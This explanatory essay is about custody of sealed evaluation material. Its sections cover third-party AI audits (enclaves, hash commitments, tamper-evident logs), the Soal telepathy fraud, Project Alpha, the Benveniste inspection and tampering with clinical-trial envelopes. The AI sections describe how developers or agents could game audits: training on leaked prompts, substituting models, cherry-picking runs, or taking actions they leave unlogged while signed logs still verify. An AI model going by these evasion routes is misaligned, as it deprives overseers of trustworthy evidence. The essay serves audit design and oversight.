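# Tamper-evident custody of sealed evaluation materials in third-party audits

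## What a seal can prove, and to whom

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an organisation that did not build the system tests it. This organisation, the auditor, may look for dangerous abilities, ways round the safeguards, or evidence that the developer's safety claims hold. Many audits depend on material that must be protected, such as questions the developer must not see in advance, a model the auditor must not copy, or records that nobody may alter. The parties seal this material in a container, which may be an encrypted file, a database or a protected processor. Older fields with the same problem use envelopes and bottles. The audited party, meaning the organisation, person or AI system under test, can often reach the container, so someone has to decide how much an apparently unbroken seal proves.

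Google DeepMind announced one such audit in August 2026, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The auditor, a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), brought prompts on subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm. MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Google brought the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the numbers that make up the trained model. The prompts and weights went into a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts what it works on so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that without something like this, either the evaluator has to risk handing over the prompts or the developer has to risk handing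 over the weights. Any run of this kind also produces a log of the inputs and the model's answers.

The developer has the most to gain from reading the prompts, since it can train on them. This can also happen by accident, because text that passes through a company's servers can end up in later training data. A developer that could change the prompts, or replace the whole set, would want easier ones. The auditor may also be tempted to drop or reword a question after seeing an awkward answer.

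Anyone who can read a model's weights can copy the model, and rivals, thieves and hostile states would all like a copy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list theft and manipulation of the model among the risks of giving outsiders access. The developer may also be tempted to replace the model, and could submit a better-behaved one than it sells. A workshop report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), treats this as a current technical problem, since an auditor or user needs to know whether the model now running is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

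The log contains both prompts and answers, so anyone who reads it also sees the test. The audited party would gain by deleting a bad answer, and perhaps more by replacing the log of a bad run with the log of a good one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives preventing developers from picking out their best runs as one reason for stable outside access to a model.

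### Secrecy, integrity and completeness

Secrecy means that nobody read the content without permission, integrity means that nobody changed it, and completeness means that nobody left anything out. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. People probably confuse them because an unbroken envelope seems to prove all three.

Secrecy, integrity and completeness can each fail while the others hold. Reading or copying a digital file does not change it, so if an engineer copies the prompts, every check for alteration will still pass. A courier who cannot read an encrypted file can still delete it or replace it with another encrypted file. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. That score can be genuine and still mislead anyone who does not know about the other 26. Conversely, a full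 set of answers, one for every question, may include several that somebody has edited.

The gap between integrity and completeness matters most for logs. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails and keeps a signed log. Each entry is linked to the one before, so later edits can be detected. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. Zhao notes that financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events happened and whether the books record every event.

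Zhao also proves that a better signature would not help. Suppose an examiner has only the agent's own log, and every logged action obeyed the rules. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may have also taken a forbidden action and not logged it. The log is the same in both cases, so any procedure that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. It can never soundly conclude that the agent obeyed the rules, because that is false in the second case. But one authenticated violation is enough to refute the claim, however many other records are missing.

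Designers of logging tools mostly concede that a tamper-evident log may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. The integrity check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, accepts an empty log or one missing its last entries. Completeness has to be built into the system that carries out the actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an enforcement point that every external action must pass through and that records each action before carrying it out.

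A second record kept by another party also helps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they did. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls from its record on 19 of 28 runs with one model, without any tampering, because it had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers then kept their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model and compared it with the harness's record in both directions. On one group of runs, for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

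### Seals and locks

A tamper-resistant container makes interference difficult, while a tamper-evident container leaves a trace of interference that a competent check can find but does not prevent it. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Roger Johnston, who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that broke seals professionally, distinguishes seals from locks by pointing out that many seals are easy to break and that their value lies in being hard to repair. A "tamper-proof" seal would be a contradiction, since a seal that nobody can disturb cannot record a disturbance.

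*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. Cutting a seal off does not defeat it, because the next inspector will see the damage. Johnston's team defeated every seal it studied. Whether a seal works therefore depends heavily on what Johnston calls its use protocol, the whole routine of buying, storing, fitting, inspecting and recording it. Inspection is a weak point even among professionals. At a symposium on security seals, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance when the team asked them to identify which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with using simple tools.

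The same distinction holds for digital seals. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging design for AI-assisted work, offers only tamper-evidence. According to its description, whoever controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute the chain of fingerprints to match. The remedy is to lodge the latest fingerprint with an outside party, because a fingerprint that only the audited party holds proves very little to anyone else.

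A seal also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the item, when, and in what condition they passed it on. In the *chain of custody* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the record includes each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and its purpose. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, applies the idea to systems and data too. The record narrows down who could have interfered with the item, provided the people who write it are honest.

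### A commitment, worked through

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A commitment uses a published fingerprint to bind someone to a file's content without revealing it. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare this to handing over a locked box now and its key later.

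Suppose an auditor writes a file of 200 test questions with marking instructions. On Monday the auditor computes the file's hash and publishes it. On Wednesday the model is tested. On Friday the auditor releases the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with Monday's. If the auditor had reworded question 17 on Thursday, after reading the model's answer to it, the two hashes would differ. Cryptographers call the published hash binding because the auditor could change the file undetected only by finding two different files with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do if the hash function is sound.

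Suppose that on Tuesday one of the auditor's staff emailed the file to the developer. Friday's hash still matches Monday's because the file hasn't changed, even though the developer's model has been exposed to every question. The commitment protects the developer and the public against an auditor who changes the test after committing to it, but it does not protect the auditor against a leak.

The auditor could also have committed to ten files and opened only the one that gave the result it wanted, so somebody has to count the commitments as well as check them. Opening the file to everyone makes its questions unusable in later tests, so the owner of a reserve set like MLCommons' might open it only to a third person. Nor can a hash measure the size of a change. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that repeating a developer's tests may involve a "near-identical" version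 of the model. Two such versions would have different hashes, which would not show whether the developer had fixed a trivial fault or trained the model for the test.

A hash binds the auditor to a short answer but does not hide it. Suppose the auditor hashes each expected answer separately, to reveal them one at a time, and the answer to question 17 is a four-digit number. The developer can hash all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second and see which one matches. The standard fix, given in Silde's university lecture *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* (2025), is for the auditor to append a long random string to the answer before hashing, keep the string secret, and reveal both at the end. With 128 random bits, a guesser would have to try about 3 × 10^38 strings for each of the 10,000 candidates.

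Halevi and Micali caution that a hash function can be collision-free (nobody can find two inputs with the same output) and still leak part of its input, so simple padding hides the answer only if the function has further properties. Their basic scheme avoids that assumption. The sender picks a long random string x and a randomising function h such that h(x) equals the message, then publishes h and the hash of x. Whoever later receives x can check its hash and compute the message. Before then, even a receiver with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about the message.

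### The trusted intermediary

When the two sides cannot settle matters with mathematics, they bring in a trusted intermediary, a person or body that holds, carries or checks sealed material because the two sides do not trust each other with it. One party can have more than one role. In the Gemini test, AVERI was the auditor, but it also encrypted and decrypted MLCommons's prompts, so MLCommons had to trust AVERI with them. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about which software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this puts Google in the verification path and increases the trust the other parties must place in it.

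Who pays the auditor also matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by independence. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by a second team in the same organisation, then a separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays, and at the top a third party such as a regulator. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores for independence, the systems it runs on and its evidence. That seems the right rule, since excellent cryptography does not make up for an auditor who would prefer not to find problems.

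### How custody fails

Custody of sealed material can fail in six ways.

1. Someone falsifies the content before sealing it.
2. Someone reads the content without opening the container.
3. Someone opens the container and reseals it.
4. Someone replaces the whole container with another.
5. The container carries evidence of tampering, and nobody checks it.
6. Someone deceives the intermediary, or the intermediary favours one side.

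A hash held by an outsider works well for detecting resealing and replacement, as long as somebody checks the material against it. It cannot detect falsification before sealing. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then made it write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserting an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. A hash also doesn't stop anyone from reading the content without opening the container. In AI testing this takes no skill, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt in plain text as the auditor sends it, however well the auditor guards the original file.

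Johnston's team counted at least 105 distinct attacks on physical seals, and some do not involve tampering with the seal itself. An insider can fit the wrong seal, or fit the right one before the door is closed. Someone can alter the serial number in the records, or change the inspection report. Inspectors also sometimes claim to have checked a seal when they have not, a practice known as gundecking. To counter this, the team built seals that hold a secret number, which changes over time and is erased when the container is opened. An inspector can report the right number only by going to look at the seal.

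## Sealed codes in tests of disputed scientific claims

Tests of claims that most scientists disbelieve often depend on a sealed code, a list of which card was the target or which test tube held the active substance. If the person guessing the card or counting the cells can see the code, a success is very weak evidence for the claim. Clinical trials hide treatment assignments in envelopes for much the same reason. In tests of telepathy and homeopathy, though, at least one side usually suspects the other of cheating, so both sides have written a good deal about who handled the code.

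### Soal's target lists

Between 1941 and 1943 Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer at London University, worked with K. M. Goldney to test Basil Shackleton for telepathy. The Psi Encyclopedia article *Samuel George Soal* describes the routine. An experimenter with a prepared list of digits from 1 to 5 held up one digit at a time at a hole in a screen. The "agent" sat behind the screen and looked at the matching card in a row of five animal pictures. She had shuffled the row beforehand, so nobody else knew which animal went with which digit. Shackleton wrote down his guesses in the next room. After 50 guesses, another experimenter carried his sheet in, translated the guesses into digits with the first experimenter and wrote them next to the targets.

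Shackleton's guesses matched the next card, which the agent had not yet looked at, more often than chance would allow. Scott (1988), one of the statisticians who later discredited the series, writes in *S.G. Soal* that parapsychologists treated it as a model of rigour. At the end of each session, with witnesses watching, the experimenters copied the score sheets by hand and then posted the copies to C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher who later defended the results in print.

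The weak point was the list of digits. According to the 1943 report, which Garton quotes at length in *Soal's Target Digits*, Soal usually took the digits from a printed table of logarithms. He looked up every hundredth number and kept the last digit of its logarithm if it was between 1 and 5. One pass through the table gave about 450 digits, enough for 18 runs of 25 guesses. Soal did this alone in his lodgings and kept the lists locked up until the day of the sitting. The lock protected the lists from Shackleton and the agent, but Soal still had access to them.

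The copies sent to Broad could not rule out tampering either, because each was sent only after the targets and guesses were side by side on the sheet. After that, Soal could not change the record without contradicting the copy in Cambridge, but the copyist would faithfully reproduce anything he had altered earlier. Copying even destroyed evidence, since a 1 overwritten as a 4 becomes an ordinary 4 in a handwritten copy.

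The fraud would have required altering only a couple of digits in each run of 25. Chance gives five hits per run. Soal's later subject Gloria Stewart averaged 25 per cent, or a little over six hits, and the Psi Encyclopedia puts Shackleton's level close to hers.

Gretl Albert, who served as agent, reported seeing Soal change 1s into 4s and 5s on the sheets. Goldney wrote a full account at the time, but Soal prevented its publication until 1960 by threatening to sue for libel. According to the published report, the original sheets were in the archives of the Society for Psychical Research. When sceptics asked to see them in 1956, Soal said he had lost them on a train years before, which left only Broad's copies.

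In 1973 Scott and P. Haskell found in the surviving data the statistical pattern that Albert's story predicted. It appeared in three of the 40 sittings, including the one in which Albert made her observation, and could account for the whole effect in those three. Most parapsychologists who commented still defended Soal.

Betty Markwick settled the dispute in 1978. Working from Broad's copies, she found that Soal had reused stretches of target digits from one run to another. The reuse was not suspicious in itself and may only have saved Soal some work, but it let Markwick compare the repeated stretches. Some contained extra digits that were missing from the other version, and these were nearly always hits. Pollock reports in *The ESP Experiments of Soal* that without them the scores fell to chance. The likely method was to leave gaps or easily altered digits in the list, then fill in or change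 them once the guesses were known.

It is debatable how much of the series this discredits. Garton points out that Markwick's statistics rest on 13 of the 529 runs, and that in 1985 Markwick called the evidence "virtually conclusive" only for some runs in two sittings. Garton also searched the logarithm tables again, using 30 of the published target series, and found signs that the digits had come from there, contrary to the conclusion of an earlier search. As Garton says, this does not clear Soal, because he could have drawn the digits honestly and altered them later. A better objection is that in some runs an experimenter picked each target on the spot by drawing a counter from a bag. Altering a list could not explain success in those runs, so Soal would have needed some other trick.

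Markwick nevertheless concluded that all of Soal's card-guessing work must be discredited, and that seems right. Nobody can separate the honest runs from the rest, and Soal, the only person who could have vouched for the lists, had falsified some of them.

The outside copy stopped Soal from later rewriting the records to hide the original fraud, though it did not prevent or reveal the fraud itself. The records of the Stewart experiments suggest what he might otherwise have done. When Markwick and Donald West examined those records from 2000 onwards, they found that Soal had rewritten most of the score sheets in the 1950s, with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. He had sometimes dated a sheet "50" and corrected it to "40". Faint dents in the paper showed that he had written one copy on top of the next blank sheet. The surviving originals had visible changes to the targets, which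 the neat copies concealed.

Giving Broad a copy of the target list before each sitting would have exposed the alterations that Albert described. The copy would have served the same purpose as a published hash of a set of test questions, except that Broad would have had to keep it secret. The guesses need the same protection, because a cheat who cannot alter the targets can alter the guesses instead. Soal came close to this in four sessions with Stewart in Antwerp and the agents in London. Stewart posted her guess sheets to Soal, who brought the envelopes, apparently unopened, to his co-worker Frederick Bateman. The sheets that survive look genuine, but Soal could have steamed the envelopes open, read the guesses and rearranged the pencilled codes on his own score sheets to fit. If Stewart had posted the sheets straight to Bateman, Soal would not have handled them, and the seals would hardly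 have mattered.

### Project Alpha

In 1979 Washington University in St Louis had just opened the McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research under a physicist, Peter Phillips. Two young conjurors, Michael Edwards and Steve Shaw, came to the laboratory separately, claimed to be psychics, and cheated in its tests. They were working with James Randi, a stage magician known for exposing such claims, who called the hoax Project Alpha.

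The CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), a background paper circulated inside the US government, reproduces the Washington Post's account of what the laboratory allowed. In one test, the staff gave Edwards specially insulated, stapled envelopes and asked him to describe the pictures inside. They then sent him alone into a quiet room to concentrate. Edwards removed the staples, looked at the pictures, then put the staples back and bent them into their old shape.

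He once dropped a staple in the dark and could not find it, which left clear evidence that the envelope had been tampered with. Just before the staff opened the envelope, Edwards asked to feel it once more, announced what was in it and ripped it open himself. The laboratory scored his answer as a hit. If only staff had been allowed to open envelopes, and only after counting the staples, the hoax would probably have ended that day.

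Other tests failed earlier in the chain of custody. In one, the staff laid a metal rod in a plastic mould meant to stop anyone from bending it, but the conjurors had bent it before it went in and then turned it slowly so that the bend seemed to appear. In another, Phillips and three others each closed a fist round several straight keys, and one key was later found bent. The laboratory's report stated that "Edwards was never allowed contact with the keys", but Edwards said that he had picked them up and bent them while nobody was paying attention. The experimenters had written a false custody record in good faith because they assumed that only what they had permitted had happened.

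Randi sent the researchers 22 letters that warned of Edwards and Shaw's tricks, suggested specific ways to catch fakery and offered help. He had also told the pair to confess at once if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking. According to Randi, Phillips never asked. Phillips later said he had trusted his subjects completely and had at one point been "80 percent sure" that their powers were real.

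Popular accounts of the hoax tend to leave out that the laboratory changed its approach. Storm and Phillips (2015) say in *The Project Alpha Papers* that the staff took Randi's advice in the summer of 1981, by which time they had also heard a rumour that the two were tricksters. They added words such as "apparently" to the report they were about to present. Michael Thalbourne, who joined as principal researcher late that year, then ran tests under strict controls. The effects vanished, and the laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982, months before Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983.

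Phillips defends the early laxity as exploration, in which subjects are first left free to show what they can do. This defence has some merit, and the laboratory never published a claim that the two were psychic. But even an exploratory test cannot distinguish trickery from clairvoyance if the subject may handle the sealed envelope alone, because both would produce the same envelope and the same correct answer. The dispute was also partly about how to treat subjects. Martin Gardner, a science writer and committed sceptic, recommended hidden cameras, and Phillips replied that the university's committee on human subjects would have objected.

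The sociologist Harry Collins made what seems the most useful suggestion. He argued that magicians need not attend the experiments if researchers publish a strict protocol and challenge magicians to beat it. Johnston's team did something similar with security seals. This approach uses a deceiver's skills before the test, when a weakness can simply be fixed, and doesn't rely on the deceiver's word to decide whether somebody else cheated.

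### Nature visits Benveniste

Five years later Randi was such a witness. Jacques Benveniste ran a laboratory at Clamart, near Paris, for INSERM, the French medical research institute. His team worked with basophils, white blood cells whose granules take up a dye. An antibody called anti-IgE makes the cells lose their granules, so fewer stained cells are visible under the microscope. The team reported that this still happened after they had diluted the antibody so much that no molecule of it was likely to remain. A litre of a one-molar solution contains about 6 × 10^23 molecules, so 24 tenfold dilutions leave less than one molecule per litre on average. If the result was real, water could carry the effect of a substance that was no longer there, as homeopaths believe.

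Nature published the paper in June 1988 with an editorial that invited readers to look for flaws in it. The journal had made acceptance conditional on an inspection of the laboratory, according to Benveniste and Jurgens in *On the Role of Stage Magicians in Biological Research*. The inspectors were John Maddox, who edited Nature, Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct at the US National Institutes of Health, and Randi. Dixon recalls in *A Brief History Of Dubious Science* that an earlier Nature editor had also gone to a Paris laboratory with Randi to debunk unorthodox results.

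A sealed code was desirable because telling an intact basophil from a degranulated one is often a matter of judgement, and a counter who knows which tube is which can drift towards the expected answer without being dishonest. The claim's predictions were also loose enough that it would be easy to see a pattern once the labels were known. Sampson (1989), in *When Not to Believe the Unbelievable*, noted that peaks of activity lay on average about four dilutions from the neighbouring troughs, and that the original paper allowed them to shift by one or two dilutions each time. A peak in one run could therefore move most of the way towards a trough in the next.

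The team's report, *"High-dilution" Experiments a Delusion* (Maddox, Randi and Stewart, 1988), covers seven runs. The first three were open, meaning that the counter knew which sample was which. In the fourth she counted coded samples. These four runs broadly favoured Benveniste. The last three runs failed. They were strictly double-blind, so neither the person preparing the wells nor the person counting the cells knew the code. Benveniste and Jurgens report four successes and a fifth experiment that "didn't work", apparently counting the last three runs as one. That count isn't absurd, but it obscures how the results changed when the blinding became strict.

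For the strict runs, according to Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory*, the investigators wrapped the code in foil, sealed it in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling. The foil would stop anyone from reading the code by holding the envelope up to a light. The envelope was supposed to show whether anyone had opened it, and anyone who wanted to reach it needed a ladder. The investigators also photographed notebooks and videotaped the researchers. They watched Randi too, because of his reputation for sleight of hand, and he entertained the laboratory with magic tricks during one crucial test.

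Benveniste found these precautions insulting. In a letter to Nature, he asked why the investigators had not simply kept the code in a pocket, and answered that they wanted to catch the villains in the act. He may well have been right about their motive, but keeping the code in a pocket would have been worse for him. An investigator who held the code could have changed it after seeing the counts and turned a success into a failure, and one of the investigators was a professional conjuror. With the envelope on the ceiling, both sides could see it while they were in the room, though nobody could see it at night.

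#### The envelope and the stepladder

According to Benveniste and Jurgens, the report published in Nature after the visit said Randi had noticed that someone had tampered with the paper on the ceiling and that a light stepladder leaning against a nearby wall had changed position overnight. The report accused no one. It criticised the laboratory for making no substantial effort to exclude systematic error, including the bias of the person counting, and concluded that the researchers had deluded themselves.

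The accusation of fraud came later and outside the report. Elie Shneour, a biochemist and prominent Californian sceptic, visited the laboratory that September. In a companion piece to Sampson's, he writes that two of the three investigators had since alleged fraud, and that he had heard both do so without qualification. Science Frontiers, summarising Benveniste's protests, reports that Randi called the results "fraudulent" in a Lisbon newspaper.

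Benveniste and Jurgens reply that Randi accused nobody and claimed no discovery during the visit, and that the laboratory first read about his observation in print. They add that nobody else had noticed anything, and that the supposed tampering came before the experiment that failed, which leaves the tamperer without an obvious motive.

The delay matters mainly because it limits what anyone can check. If tampering is reported immediately, people can examine the flap together, photograph the tape, and ask who was in the building and whether a cleaner moved the ladder. Weeks later, they have only a recollection to go on. Randi might have had a reason to keep quiet, such as not wanting to alert a suspect before the code was opened, but he could still have shown Maddox and Stewart what he saw at once and had all three sign a dated note.

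The fact that nobody else noticed is weaker evidence than Benveniste and Jurgens suppose. Researchers in St Louis had looked straight at a stapled envelope without noticing that a staple was missing, and a magician might see what an immunologist overlooks. But expertise is less of a guarantee than Randi's defenders might like, given how badly the professionals did in Johnston's test with the food packages. An inspector's confidence is weak evidence unless somebody has measured how often that inspector raises false alarms on untouched packages. A colleague could easily have tested Randi this way by secretly opening half of a dozen envelopes and having him inspect them all.

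The third point is the strongest. If somebody at Clamart had climbed the ladder and read the code, wanting the experiment to work, it should have worked. The failure suggests that nobody read the code, that whoever tried could not get through the foil, or that the counts were already on paper and could no longer be adjusted. In each case the negative result stands. Although a disturbed seal would have ruined a success, which might have come from the code and not from the antibody, it does much less damage to a failure.

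The one exception is that someone who altered or replaced the code could have hidden a real effect, because correct counts would no longer have matched their labels. The sceptics were the ones with a motive to do this. No evidence suggests that they did, but the envelope alone could not rule it out. A second copy of the code, held by someone both sides trusted, would have ruled it out.

Some invented numbers show how little the observation can establish. Suppose a neutral inspector would report a disturbance in 80 per cent of opened envelopes and 10 per cent of unopened ones. Such a report multiplies the odds of tampering by eight. If the inspector expects to find cheating and would report a disturbance in 40 per cent of unopened envelopes, the same report only doubles the odds. The failed run also affects the estimate. If a cheat with the code would fail one time in ten, and an honest laboratory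 with no real effect to measure would fail nine times in ten, the failure divides the odds of cheating with the code by nine. Taking the report and the failure together, such cheating looks less likely than it did before anybody examined the envelope.

The exact figures don't matter, and a reader who trusts Randi more can change them. But the value of an ambiguous mark as evidence depends almost entirely on how often the inspector would report one when nothing had happened, and nobody knows that rate when the only witness is a partisan. This is a problem even if Randi told the truth, because his years of catching fakes would affect how he interpreted a crooked piece of tape.

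Shneour concluded that there was no compelling evidence of fraud, partly because the laboratory was so open. Benveniste let visitors photocopy whatever they liked, and the technicians belonged to a strong union and, Shneour thought, would have gone to the press at the first sign of trickery. These are decent arguments against a conspiracy involving the whole laboratory, but they are little help in judging whether one person tampered with an envelope one night.

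Shneour also reports that on 22 April 1988, before the Nature visit, Benveniste had a legal official in Clamart, Maître Simart, seal the codes of a blinded experiment on the spot. Simart swore a four-page deposition about the procedure, and Shneour, who obtained a copy, considered it impeccable. This was better custody than the ceiling because the official had no stake in homeopathy and recorded the steps in writing, under oath. But like the ceiling seal, it satisfied the side that arranged it: Benveniste had chosen the official, and Maddox's team did not have access to the codes.

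### Later blinded tests

Benveniste then handed the blinding to outsiders. Alfred Spira, a statistician, and his research unit took charge of a new series of high-dilution experiments, and the results appeared in the Comptes Rendus of the French Academy of Sciences in 1991. Benveniste and Jurgens say that Spira's group designed and ran the experiments entirely, and that the results confirmed the original findings. Benveniste, whose claim was under test, was also an author of the paper. Still, the new arrangement answers the complaint about 1988 fairly directly, because the people who controlled the code were neither stage magicians nor members of Benveniste's laboratory.

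The sealed code did not settle the scientific question, because even a well-kept code rules out only one explanation for a positive result, that the counters knew the answers. Contaminated tubes or a flawed statistical analysis can still produce a false positive when the blinding is perfect. Independent replication is a better test for those problems. Hirst and colleagues at University College London repeated the basophil experiment for a 1993 paper in Nature and found nothing that fitted the original claim.

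By then Benveniste had moved on to testing whether a magnetic field could erase the activity of a high dilution. His team asked physicists to try this, and reported picking out the erased tube correctly in some 100 blind experiments, from which it inferred that the activity was electromagnetic. By 1998 the team was claiming that it could record the activity on a computer disk and send it over the internet.

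The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, asked for a test of this claim. *Can Specific Biological Signals Be Digitized?* (Jonas et al., 2006) reports the test, which examined whether a digital recording of a substance that slows blood clotting would itself slow clotting. The organisers had clearly thought about the trouble at Clamart. Their team included Benveniste, a sceptic, a statistician and a specialist in managing conflict, so neither camp was solely responsible for watching the other.

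Jonas and colleagues found no replicable effect. They saw some apparently positive results, but these were associated with the presence of one investigator from Benveniste's laboratory. They looked for an ordinary cause, such as contamination, a difference in pipetting, or a breach of the blinding or randomisation. They observed none that would explain the results, but said they could not rule these causes out.

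This finding is more useful than a moved stepladder because anyone can repeat the comparison by running the experiment with and without that person present, and it does not depend on one observer's impression of an envelope. It also shows a limit of sealed codes, since an unbroken seal does not rule out influences that bypass the code. Benveniste had noticed the pattern too, and he explained it by saying that some people consistently obtain digital effects while others get none, or block them. If that were so, no failed run could count against the claim, however well guarded the code was, because somebody in the room might have blocked the effect.

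## Sealed treatment envelopes in clinical trials

A clinical trial has to hide which treatment the next patient will get, whereas the envelope on the ceiling of Benveniste's laboratory hid what was already in the tubes.

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. If this works, the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in things nobody has measured, so a large difference in recovery is probably due to the treatment. But patients arrive one at a time, and a clinician decides whether to enrol each one. Suppose the clinician knows that the next place is for a new operation and thinks a frail patient would do badly with it. The clinician can declare him ineligible, describe the trial in discouraging terms, or ask him to come back next week, when the next place may be for the old operation. Even if the list of treatments was random, after a few dozen such decisions the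 new operation has the fitter patients and looks better than it is.

Allocation concealment means hiding the next treatment assignment until the patient has entered the trial. It differs from blinding, which hides the treatment after that point. A surgeon cannot be blind to the operation, but Schulz (1995) points out in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* that any trial can conceal the next assignment.

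The usual container for treatment assignments is an envelope. Most people regard the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis as the first proper randomised trial, according to Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*. The trial used envelopes with only a hospital's name and a number on the outside. Once a panel had accepted a patient, staff at a central office opened the envelope and told the hospital which treatment to give. Many later trials kept the envelopes but gave them to the recruiting clinicians.

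Schulz and Grimes (2002) describe how sealed treatment envelopes should work. Someone numbers the envelopes in advance and puts a treatment card in each, with foil or cardboard so that nobody can read the card by holding the envelope up to a bright light. The clinician enrols a patient, takes the next envelope in order, and writes the patient's name and details on it before opening it. Carbon paper inside copies the name on to the card. A skipped envelope leaves a gap in the numbers, and writing the name first commits the clinician to a patient before the treatment is known.

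These precautions don't stop someone who opens an envelope early and reseals it. Torgerson (1999) explains in *Randomisation methods* that a clinician who has peeked can put off recruiting until a suitable patient turns up. The envelopes will then still be in order, with the right name on each.

### What clinicians admitted

Over eight years, Schulz, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a colleague ran more than 20 workshops for medical residents and junior faculty, with 20 to 25 people in each. They promised participants anonymity and asked who had deciphered a trial's treatment assignment sequence or seen someone else do it. Participants usually kept an uneasy silence until one person spoke up and others followed. At every workshop, more than half described at least one case.

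This does not mean that clinicians subverted half of all trials, because some participants had worked on more than ten trials and Schulz had no count of the trials behind the stories. He concludes only that deciphering is more than a rare occurrence.

Most methods took little effort. Some trials posted the sequence on a bulletin board, and clinicians checked it before enrolling anyone. Other clinicians held thin envelopes up to a light bulb, felt for differences in weight, or opened unnumbered envelopes until they found the treatment they wanted. A few defeated numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes by taking them to the "hot light", an intense lamp in the radiology department. One participant had given up trying to break a scheme that used coded drug containers when she found an attending physician searching the principal investigator's files for the list at night and, impressed by his diligence,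 helped him search.

Schulz did not ask about motives, but some people volunteered them. Many did not understand what the secrecy was for. One doctor wanted practice in vaginal rather than abdominal hysterectomies. *Planning a clinical research study* mentions residents who held envelopes to a bright light to avoid bothering senior doctors late at night with the more involved treatment. Paludan-Müller and colleagues report a 2009 web survey in which 30 people gave details of subverted or unconcealed trials. A frequent reason was to give the patients who needed it most the treatment that seemed best. Another was to show that a favoured treatment worked.

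These two motives can bias a trial in opposite directions. A doctor who wants to prove that a new drug works will give it to patients likely to recover anyway, while a doctor who wants to help will give it to the sickest, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Paludan-Müller and colleagues suggest that this is why estimates of the average bias vary so much. A 1995 analysis found that poorly concealed trials exaggerated treatment effects by 41 per cent, but a 2012 overview of seven such studies found 7 per cent. Even when the average is small, a single trial may be badly biased, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

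### The hernia trial

*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few detailed accounts of a trial whose own organisers caught tampering. In the mid-1990s, 28 clinicians at 23 centres in the UK and Ireland enrolled 654 patients in a trial of a new hernia operation. For the first 327 patients, each clinician held a stack of sealed, numbered envelopes. After enrolling a patient, the clinician sent the trial office a form with the envelope number and the patient's details. For the other 327, clinicians telephoned the office, which entered the patient's details in a database and told them which treatment was assigned.

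The organisers noticed that, in the envelope phase, patients who got the new operation were younger than those in the control group. They then compared the two groups' ages for each of the five clinicians who had recruited the most patients.

| Median age of patients | Envelopes: new operation | Envelopes: control | Telephone: new operation | Telephone: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 59 | 63 | 59 | 57 |
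| Clinician 1 | 62 | 61 | 57 | 57 |
| Clinician 2 | 43 | 52 | 60 | 51 |
| Clinician 3 | 57 | 72 | 61 | 70 |
| Clinician 4 | 33 | 69 | 63 | 65 |
| Clinician 5 | 47 | 72 | 57 | 62 |

In the envelope phase, the overall gap and the gaps for clinicians 3, 4 and 5 were all statistically significant. Without tampering, randomisation would produce a gap as large as clinician 4's less than once in a thousand attempts. The evidence against clinician 5 is weaker on its own, with a p-value of 0.03. The organisers ran six such tests, one for each busy clinician and one for everyone else, and six untampered sets of envelopes would give at least one p-value that low about one time in six. No gap in the telephone phase was significant, although clinician 3 recruited only four patients by telephone, too few to test.

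Age was a useful variable to check because the new operation probably required a longer general anaesthetic, which gave clinicians a reason to keep older and frailer patients away from it. Every patient's form also included age, which the operation could not change.

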